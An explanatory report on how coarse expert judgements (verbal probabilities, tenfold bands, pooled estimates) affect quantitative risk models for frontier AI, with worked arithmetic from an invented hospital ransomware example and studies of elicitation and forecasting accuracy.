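# Can coarse expert judgement support quantitative risk models for frontier AI?

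## Risk models and the three kinds of coarse judgement

A quantitative risk model combines the probabilities and sizes of separate events to estimate how likely a harm is and how large it would be. The method comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. In 1975 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, whose analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, gave each event a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale application of the technique to a complex engineered system. Researchers now build similar models for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The harms they study include cyberattacks and biological attacks that people carry out with an AI system's help, and the loss of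 human control over such a system.

Experts supply most of the probabilities in these models. They often answer in words or wide ranges, and they disagree with one another. Modellers also often simplify events to "happens" or "does not happen". How much this coarseness matters depends on where it enters the calculation and how the result will be used.

### What a risk model computes

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write this as a multiplication:

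expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

For deliberate misuse, modellers further split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. An AI system can raise either number, since it may let people attack who could not have before and let existing attackers work faster. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, number of attempts or damage that comes from access to an AI system. To estimate it, modellers work out the risk without AI and then assess how AI changes each factor.

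Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, because no such catastrophe has occurred and good records of near misses hardly exist. Waiting for these outcomes in order to test the model would defeat its purpose.

Other evidence covers part of the gap. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) show that an AI system has a capability, but not how often anyone would use it or with what result. Incident reports are patchy, and public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part. Studies that compare people's performance with and without an AI system come closer to what modellers want to measure, but they are expensive, and developers soon replace the system tested. Modellers therefore take something measurable, such as a benchmark score, as a risk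 indicator and ask experts to translate it into a probability. A planned procedure for getting such answers is called elicitation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used nine cybersecurity experts for one attack scenario.

### One hazard in numbers

In an invented example, criminals use an AI system to attack small hospitals. An attack does harm only if they get into the network, stay undetected and encrypt the patient records. They make 20 attempts a year, and each success costs $2 million. Experts put the chance of getting in at 0.3, the chance of then staying undetected at 0.5, and the chance of then encrypting the records at 0.4.

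This is an event chain: a sequence of steps that must all succeed before harm follows. Out of 100 attempts, 70 never get in, 15 end when the hospital notices the intruder, 9 fail at the encryption and 6 succeed. The calculation is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

20 × 0.06 × $2 million = $2.4 million a year.

The $2.4 million is a long-run average. In any year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%, if the attempts are independent.

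A step can also have more than one route. Attackers might get in with a stolen password (probability 0.2) or through a software flaw (0.125). If the two routes are independent, the probability of getting in is the chance that at least one works, which is 1 − (0.8 × 0.875) = 0.3.

The chain does not show why steps succeed. A Bayesian network can. It is a diagram of uncertain variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probability for every state of the variables that point to it. Suppose that half of the attackers are skilled and half are not, and draw an arrow from skill to each of the three steps. The probability tables, for the case in which the earlier steps have succeeded, might look like this:

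| Step | Skilled attacker | Unskilled attacker | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets in | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Stays undetected | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Encrypts the records | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A skilled attacker succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 and an unskilled one with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. The average over all attempts is therefore 0.122, about twice the earlier 0.06, even though the average at each step still matches the experts' original figure. The expected loss rises to about $4.9 million. The attackers who get in are mostly skilled, so they also do better at the later steps. Experts who pictured an average attacker at every step would miss this. Murray and colleagues recommend a shared variable of this kind wherever one cause affects several steps.

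Experts can also give ranges instead of single numbers, and Monte Carlo sampling carries those ranges through to the result. In the simple chain, experts might give probabilities of 0.1 to 0.5 for getting in, 0.3 to 0.7 for staying undetected and 0.2 to 0.6 for encrypting the records. A computer picks one value from each range, say 0.22, 0.61 and 0.35, and calculates an expected loss of $1.9 million. Its next picks might be 0.41, 0.55 and 0.52, which give $4.7 million. After many thousands of rounds, the results form a distribution. If all values within a range are equally likely and the picks are independent, the mean is still $2.4 million and the standard deviation is about $1.3 million. The most extreme combinations would give $0.24 million and $8.4 million, but they almost never come up.

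In Murray and colleagues' method, this spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs. It leaves out chance variation from year to year. They warn that their method probably understates the total where rare, very large losses make up much of the risk.

### Words, errors and missing states

A coarse judgement is an expert estimate given as a word, a wide band or a rough number. People tend to use the term for three separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

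Sometimes the expert gives a word instead of a number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found undefined qualifiers such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" in the safety frameworks of AI companies. An expert who calls it "likely" that the hospital attackers stay undetected might mean 0.55 or 0.9. The expected loss is $2.6 million at 0.55 and $4.3 million at 0.9, and the modeller has to choose between them. Bands are less ambiguous because they have stated edges. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues with nine levels of likelihood and six of severity. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to precise probabilities for new or very rare events, where historical data are scarce. But a band from 0.1 to 0.5 still leaves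 a fivefold uncertainty in the result.

An estimate can also be wrong because of noise or bias. Suppose that the true chance of getting in is 0.3 and five experts answer 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5. Their errors are noise, which varies from estimate to estimate, and here the average is exactly 0.3. Now suppose that they answer 0.1, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.2. These experts agree more closely, but their average is 0.15, half the true value. Their estimates show bias, which is error that pushes many estimates in the same direction. Asking fifty more experts with the same leaning would not remove it. One cause of bias is that people judge vivid or recent events to be more probable than they are. Another may be that experts read the same sources. Jackson and colleagues note that industry reports may overstate threats such as phishing to drive demand, and experts who all rely on those reports could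 err in the same direction.

The remaining problem concerns the outcomes, and it would persist even if every probability were exact. Modellers like binary states, which allow a variable only two values, such as present or absent, because they keep the probability tables small. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs 8 probabilities. If all four variables have four states (such as none, mild, moderate and severe), the table needs 192, since there are 64 combinations of causes and three free probabilities for each. That is more than any panel of experts will estimate carefully for one variable.

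The yes-or-no model leaves out how much losses vary between successful attacks. Suppose the $2 million loss per success is an average over two outcomes. In five cases out of eight, the attackers encrypt a few machines and the hospital loses $0.2 million. In the other three, they encrypt everything and it loses $5 million. The yes-or-no model still gets the expected annual loss right, but it gives no chance of a single incident costing more than $4 million. A model that keeps the two sizes separate gives about a 37% chance of at least one such incident in a year.

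### Three uses of the result

The same model can be used to rank hazards, to attribute a risk to its factors, and to test the risk against a threshold. Ranking requires only the right order, so that money and attention go to the worst hazard first. Attributing a risk means finding which step or kind of uplift contributes most to the total, and so where a safeguard would help most. A risk threshold is a fixed level of risk above which a stated action is required, and testing against it requires the total to be about right. Murray and colleagues give an example from aviation, where the U.S. regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

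A model can be good enough for one of these and fail at another. Suppose that experts understate every probability by a third. If the true chances in the hospital case are 0.45, 0.75 and 0.6, the true expected loss is $8.1 million a year, but the model gives $2.4 million because it multiplies three understated probabilities. For another three-step hazard with a true expected loss of $2.7 million, the model would give $0.8 million. It still ranks the two hazards correctly. But if the regulator's limit is $5 million, the model wrongly puts the hospital hazard below it.

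The bias preserves the ranking here only because both hazards have three steps. A simple fraud with one uncertain step and a true expected loss of $4.5 million is a smaller risk than the hospital attack, but it would rank higher because the same bias enters its estimate only once, lowering it to $3 million. With a limit of $10 million, both hazards would still get the correct verdict, so a correct threshold decision does not guarantee a correct ranking either.

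Attributing a rise in risk to its causes depends on the ratio between each factor's new and old values. Suppose that before AI, criminals made 10 attempts a year with a 0.1 chance of getting in, and that they now make 20 with a 0.3 chance, while everything else stays the same. The expected loss has risen sixfold, from $0.4 million to $2.4 million, with easier entry accounting for a factor of three and the extra attempts for a factor of two. Experts who doubled both entry probabilities, to 0.2 and 0.6, would overestimate the losses but still get the attribution right, because the ratio between the probabilities would be unchanged. Other experts might believe that attempts had risen to 40 and the chance of entry only to 0.15. Their total of $2.4 million would be correct, as would any threshold decision based on it, but they would direct defenders to focus on the number of attempts when the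 larger change was in how easily attackers get in.

In the workshop report, Jackson and colleagues reach a similar position without the arithmetic. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same intervention best, which they consider useful in itself. They suggest that modellers may need conservative assumptions and upper bounds for thresholds, but that lower bounds or only the direction of an effect may be enough for setting priorities. Whether a risk model is accurate enough therefore depends on what it is used for.

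### A reassuring result from medicine

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested Bayesian networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. They found that rough probabilities reduced diagnostic accuracy only slightly, and that reducing variables from four states to two had no significant effect. If the result carries over to AI risk, modellers don't need precise probabilities, and much of the expense of careful elicitation is unnecessary.

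An obvious reason for doubt is that a diagnostic network works backwards, from observed symptoms to the disease that caused them, while an AI risk model mostly works forwards, to the probability of an event that nobody has observed. The hospital network can do both. Given that an attack has succeeded, the probability that the attacker was skilled is 0.12 ÷ 0.122, or 98%. But the experts may have been badly wrong about one entry in the table. If a skilled attacker's chance of getting in is 0.25 rather than 0.5, the diagnosis falls only from 98% to 97%, while the forecast falls by about half, from $4.9 million a year to $2.5 million.

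Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) caution in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* that predictive applications may be more sensitive to such imprecision than medical diagnosis. They added random noise to the probabilities, and suggested a further study with noise that imitates the systematic biases of human judgement.

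## Turning words and bands into probabilities

Turning an expert's words into a probability is guesswork without an agreed scale. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1961 to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy read the phrase as favourable odds and authorised the invasion.

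Organisations try to prevent such mistakes with a fixed verbal scale, which gives each permitted phrase a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for probabilities above 66%, "unlikely" for those below 33% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. U.S. intelligence agencies use a seven-step scale on which "even chance" covers 45% to 55%. A modeller can look up the expert's phrase and take a number from its range, such as the midpoint. The medical networks that Pradhan and colleagues tested also used a fixed table to turn frequency weights into probabilities.

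### What people understand by "unlikely"

A verbal probability scale works only if writers and readers both use it as defined. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers do. In the study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the authors intended and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase. One of them saw the IPCC's range, and the other saw a narrower one.

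Access to the table helped only a little. Leaving aside the phrase "more likely than not", a volunteer's lowest and highest values both agreed with the IPCC's definition in 6% of cases without the table and 14% with it. The best estimates also drifted towards the middle of the scale, especially when the sentence contained no numbers:

| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range beside the phrase |
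|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no range, the volunteers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Confusing wording may explain part of this. The researchers had rewritten four sentences to get enough low probabilities, and three of them are hard to follow because they combine "unlikely" with "not". But the problem also appeared at the high end of the scale, where a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

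*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) ran the test on 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers again placed the statements closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, the vast majority understood "very likely" as around 70%.

These respondents were members of the public reading someone else's words, whereas a risk modeller receives words that an expert has chosen. The results still matter if experts use such phrases as other people do. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes another part of the survey, in which people gave the values they attach to the phrases in daily life. For the American respondents, the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much too narrow and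 too extreme. A modeller who applies the IPCC's table to everyday language will therefore introduce a bias, because small probabilities will tend to come out too small. In the hospital example, an expert who gives the attackers a 20% chance of staying undetected might call this "very unlikely". The midpoint of the IPCC's range is 5%, so the model would show a quarter of the loss that the expert expects.

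One remedy is to fit the scale to how people ordinarily use the words. Budescu's group derived new boundaries from the American answers and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of estimates agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Printing numbers beside the words also helps. In the 2009 experiment, this cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, which is still large given that the definition was in the sentence people were reading. For a risk model, it is safer to have experts choose the number themselves, with the word beside it as a guide.

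Numbers don't help if the event itself is vague. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation. Two readers may disagree about its probability because they disagree about what counts as large. An expert judging the chance of a "serious" cyberattack faces the same difficulty.

### Bands that differ by a factor of ten

Verbal scales have few steps near zero, where the probabilities of catastrophes lie. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides this region into much finer bands. The paper sets out a procedure, with a spreadsheet workbook, for assessing general-purpose AI systems. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities and areas of knowledge, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they write scenarios as chains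 of events that lead from the system to a harm. They give each chain a likelihood level and a severity level, which a risk matrix converts into a score. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest remaining estimate, to guard against understating the risk.

The top likelihood level runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on by factors of ten down to a level between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. A final level covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion, including impossible events. Familiar events illustrate the levels, such as a natural triplet pregnancy for the level from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

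Some of these reference points are in the wrong place. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a probability of 1 in 46,656, but the table lists it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, two levels too high. The table also wrongly lists a straight flush (about 1 in 72,000) as more likely than four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200). An assessor who uses these examples to judge small probabilities will pick the wrong level.

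Once an expert has chosen a band, the modeller may need a single value from it. For the level from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the ordinary midpoint is 5.5%. This is 5.5 times too high if the true probability is 1%, but only 1.8 times too low if it is 10%. The geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two edges, evens this out:

√(0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2%

If the true probability lies within a tenfold band, the band's geometric midpoint is never more than about 3.2 times too high or too low. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over the band on a logarithmic scale, half of the errors are smaller than a factor of 1.8.

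The geometric midpoint has a drawback when the model calculates an expected loss. With the same even spread, the average probability in the band is

(0.1 − 0.01) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%.

If the hazards in the band are equally severe, using 3.2% for every one would understate their combined expected loss by about a fifth. Errors also multiply along a chain of several steps when each step has its own band.

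Bands also exaggerate small differences at their edges. Probabilities of 9.9% and 10.1% are practically the same, but they fall in different bands and become 3.2% and 32%. All three steps of the hospital attack (0.3, 0.5 and 0.4) fall into the top band, as would a step with a probability of 0.95, so all of them would become 32%. Tenfold bands suit rare events, but they discard most of what an expert knows about steps that often succeed.

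Severity bands can be even wider. In Wisakanto and colleagues' scheme, the fifth severity level runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths. Its geometric midpoint is about 42 million deaths, which could be up to 12 times too high or too low.

A modeller can also keep the whole band. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, object that single estimates hide the possible range and the assumptions behind it. The alternatives they review include interval analysis, which carries the range through the calculation, and fuzzy logic, which lets a probability count as "unlikely" to some degree and so makes the boundaries between bands gradual. If the hospital's experts placed the chance of getting in between 0.1 and 1, interval analysis would give an expected loss between $0.8 million and $8 million a year. That range represents the uncertainty correctly,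 but it doesn't establish whether the expected loss exceeds a limit of $5 million.

### What rounding cost a group of forecasters

If experts can't tell 60% from 70%, a coarse scale loses no information. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a U.S. intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the band it fell into and checked how much accuracy the forecasts lost.

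They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. On average, rounding worsened the scores by these amounts:

| Forecasters | Seven bands (2015 U.S. intelligence scale) | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
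|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most. Their percentage losses are large partly because their original errors were small. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. If rounding moves it to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, the score becomes 0.0051, which is almost 13 times worse but still very good. Such cases affect the median loss less. It was 10.2% for superforecasters with seven equal bands.

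How much accuracy a coarse scale loses depends on how much the forecaster knew. Forecasters who had received an hour's training in probability, worked in teams or answered more questions could make finer distinctions. Education and numeracy made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. If AI risk specialists forecast like the untrained individuals, using seven bands would lose almost none of their accuracy.

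The test probably understates what is lost when people communicate in words. Rounding to a midpoint assumes that the reader identifies the right band, and many readers in the IPCC experiments did not.

Rounding had mixed effects on forecasts near zero. In the lowest of the seven equal bands, which covers 0% to 14%, it made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, scores were 3.4% worse on average but 0.5% better at the median. Many had been too sure that an event would not happen, and rounding moved their forecasts away from zero. The median improvement was 7.5% with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

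Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but the forecasters used whole percentages, so their smallest forecast above zero was 1%. Even if they had given lower probabilities, the Brier score would barely have distinguished them. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 differ in score by about one millionth, although a risk model would put the expected loss a hundred times higher for the first. The study's 380 questions are also far too few to check whether events rated at 1 in 10,000 happen that often. The study therefore supports asking experts to distinguish 2% from 7%, but it can't show whether anyone can distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

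### Speed and false precision

The main argument for coarse scales is that they save effort. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to cover many kinds of harm, even if each estimate is rough, because a precise study of a few familiar hazards may miss the worst one. Bands make that workload manageable. Teams also don't have to argue over whether a probability is 2% or 3% when nobody has the data to decide.

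The other argument is that exact numbers suggest knowledge that nobody has, which is the reason the U.S. National Intelligence Council gave in 2007 for using words. But an expert with good grounds for 2% and an expert who can only say "somewhere between 1% and 10%" will choose the same band, and the modeller can't tell them apart. A number with a range around it would keep that difference. Experts also round without being told to. About half of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of ten, and another quarter were multiples of five. For fairly common events, a scale in steps of five percentage points would therefore feel natural to most experts and lose little information.

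The choice of scale matters much more near zero. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Events with probabilities of 1 in 200 and 1 in 2 million would both get this phrase, and the midpoint of 0.5% would be 10,000 times too high for the second. Tenfold levels would limit the error to a factor of 3.2 if the expert picks the right level. However, the tenfold levels in Wisakanto and colleagues' table leave a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so the table has no level for one in a billion, the figure in the U.S. aviation rule.

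## Questioning several experts and combining their answers

Even on a well-chosen scale, an answer reflects only one person's judgement. Modellers therefore usually ask several experts and pool their answers, combining them into one estimate by a stated rule. Careful questioning can reduce the errors in each answer, and the choice of pooling rule can change the result severalfold.

### From Delphi to IDEA

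In an ordinary meeting, the first or most senior person to speak can pull everyone else's numbers towards their own. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this. A facilitator sends the experts the same questions, and they answer separately and anonymously. The facilitator then returns a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons people gave, and the experts may revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the planned number is reached. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank and makes it easier for experts to change their minds. But experts who never talk to each other may not notice that they have understood a question differently.

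In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give private estimates before and after a group discussion. The protocol grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe its steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. They recommend 10 to 20 experts, although groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12. They also advise choosing people with varied backgrounds, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well.

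In the "investigate" step, each expert studies the questions and answers them without consulting the other panel members, which protects against groupthink. They may consult anyone else. The organisers hold back background data until the discussion, since people tend to anchor on a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

Each question has four parts. For the hospital attackers, they might be:

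1. Out of 100 attempts to get into a hospital network, what is the lowest plausible number of successes?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The protocol has experts consider what could push the number down or up before they give a best guess, because experts who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits such as 0 and 100. Asking about 100 attempts leaves less room for misunderstanding than asking for "the probability".

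The confidence question targets overconfidence, which makes people's ranges too narrow. Because each expert chooses a different confidence level, the analyst converts all the ranges to the same one, usually 80% or 90%:

new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here L, U and B are the lowest value, highest value and best guess, C is the expert's confidence, and S is the common level. An expert who answers 10, 50 and 30 with 60% confidence gets an 80% range of about 3 to 57. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking for a confidence level and then converting it made people less overconfident.

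The conversion works badly near zero. If an expert's best guess is 1%, with 50% confidence in a range of 0.1% to 10%, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.4%. The analyst must cut this off at zero, although the expert never suggested that the event was impossible. Stretching the range on a logarithmic scale would give about 0.03% to 40%.

IDEA omits the confidence question for one-off events, such as whether a particular attack will happen this year, because experts would have to give the probability of a probability. Murray and colleagues use all four parts in their cyber risk models, which is reasonable where a probability can be read as a success rate over many attempts.

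In the "discuss" step, the experts see everyone's answers under code names. The facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. This exposes ambiguous wording and gives the experts a reason to consider evidence against their own views. They don't have to agree, and in the "estimate" step they answer again in private, so nobody has to give in to the majority. The analyst then combines the second answers using a fixed formula, which prevents a chairperson from deciding whose opinion counts.

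Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the outlier pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates, which removed the outlier and lowered the average to 0.32, still more than twice the true value of 0.14.

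Larger trials also support IDEA. In the U.S. intelligence tournament that the Good Judgment Project also entered, adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on natural resource management and found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and that discussion further improved individual judgements. Organisers could check these answers against the truth fairly soon, so the trials provide little evidence of how well IDEA works for the probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes.

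### Five ways to pool three estimates

If three experts put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their pooled estimate depends heavily on the rule used to combine them. In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the experts' probabilities, and the odds o of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p).

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 3.7% |
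| Median | the middle estimate | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) | 1.03% |
| Weights from test questions | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | 1.7% with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 |
| Extremizing | pooled odds raised to a power greater than 1 | 0.11% with a power of 1.5 |

The three odds are 0.001001, 0.0101 and 0.1111. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 0.0104, which converts to a probability of 0.0104 ÷ 1.0104, or 1.03%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) gives the same result. Extremizing then multiplies the average log-odds by a chosen factor greater than 1, which moves the estimate away from 50%.

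The arithmetic mean is usually the right choice for calculating an expected loss. If each expert is equally likely to have the correct view, the overall probability is the average of their estimates, as the hospital's risk was the average over skilled and unskilled attackers. For a catastrophe costing $1 billion, the arithmetic mean gives an expected annual loss of $37 million. The geometric mean would give only about $10 million, because it gives little weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right.

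The arithmetic mean also suits a threshold test in which missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. However, one person's estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the 3.7%. If that person misread the question, the result is nearly useless, so a regulator should see the individual estimates too.

The geometric mean, by contrast, is sensitive to very low answers. If the most optimistic expert had answered one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. The median would stay at 1% in either case, so it protects well against careless answers at both ends.

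When ranking hazards, the best way to combine estimates depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose all three experts put a second, equally severe hazard at 2%. The arithmetic mean ranks it below the first hazard, while the median and the geometric mean rank it above. The arithmetic mean gives the better ranking if the 10% estimate for the first hazard reflects a serious theory that the other experts reject, but the median or geometric mean does if that estimate is probably a mistake.

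The geometric mean has a clear advantage when modellers want to know how much AI has changed a probability. Suppose one expert thinks AI has raised the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1%, while another thinks it was 10% before AI and still is. The arithmetic mean rises from 5.05% to 5.5%, a relative increase of only 9%, because the second expert's higher numbers dominate the average. With the geometric mean of odds, the combined probability roughly triples, which is a fairer compromise between a tenfold increase and no change.

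Forecasters extremize a combined forecast, moving it further from 50%, when each member of a group has different evidence. If five people with separate clues all say 70%, someone with all the clues might justifiably say 90%. But how far to move it has to be estimated from past forecasts, and there are none for rare catastrophes. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 moves 60% only to 65%, but it reduces 1.03% by almost a factor of ten. Many of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts near zero were already too confident, and extremizing would have made them worse.

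### Pooling ranges and whole chains

When experts give ranges, the analyst must also choose how to combine them. The standard IDEA calculation averages the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately. This is easy to explain, but it can produce a range that nobody believes. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the bounds gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow as the original ranges and overlaps with neither.

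The alternative is to average the experts' probability distributions. In this example, half the probability would lie around 0 to 1 and half around 10 to 11, so the disagreement would remain visible. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports how averaged bounds performed in 33 expert studies that included questions with known answers. In 18 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level rejected the averaged bounds as a fit to the true answers. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge such evidence but keep the simpler method of averaging bounds for now, since it doesn't require the analyst to assume a shape for each expert's distribution.

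Averaging distributions can improve the central estimate too. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. The average of their median estimates was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true figure of 200. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the averaged distribution.

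When a model multiplies probabilities along a chain of events, the analyst should also keep each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert gives both steps of an attack a probability of 0.1 and another gives both 0.9. Averaging the two experts' answers at each step and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But multiplying each expert's own answers first gives 0.01 and 0.81 for the whole attack, which average 0.41. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by taking all the numbers in each simulation round from the same expert.

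### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel out. How much it helps depends on the correlation between the experts' errors, which measures how far they tend to err in the same direction on the same question. If each expert's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

variance of the mean = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors of n experts are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the variance of their average error is σ² ÷ n, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. The variance never falls below ρσ² if every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ.

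Suppose nine experts make errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the standard deviation is 6.1 points, so the average is less accurate than that of three independent experts. Increasing the panel to a hundred people with the same correlation would reduce it only to 5.5 points. Any constant bias that the experts share adds to this error, and a larger panel doesn't reduce that bias.

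An analyst can't detect the shared error from how much the experts disagree. With a correlation of 0.3, the nine answers would typically show a standard deviation of about 8.4 points around their own average. Dividing that by the square root of nine gives an estimated uncertainty of 2.8 points, less than half the real figure. A panel of AI specialists who rely on the same sources could therefore look precise even when its average is badly wrong.

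The discussion in IDEA can therefore remove a mistake that many experts share, such as a misreading of the question, but it can also let a persuasive speaker spread a new one. The private first round at least records what the experts thought before they influenced each other. Recruiting experts who rely on different evidence directly lowers the correlation between their errors, so it may help more than recruiting additional experts from the same field.

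### Weights from test questions

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a well-informed one. Roger Cooke's classical model uses test questions to tell them apart. The experts answer these alongside the questions the modeller wants answered. The test questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the true answers, but the analyst has them at the time or gets them soon afterwards.

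For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. The model compares these shares with the actual shares and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were accurate. Cooke calls this p-value "statistical accuracy".

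Suppose that two experts answer ten test questions, and count the true answers that fall into each of the four intervals:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Overconfident expert | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.0018 |

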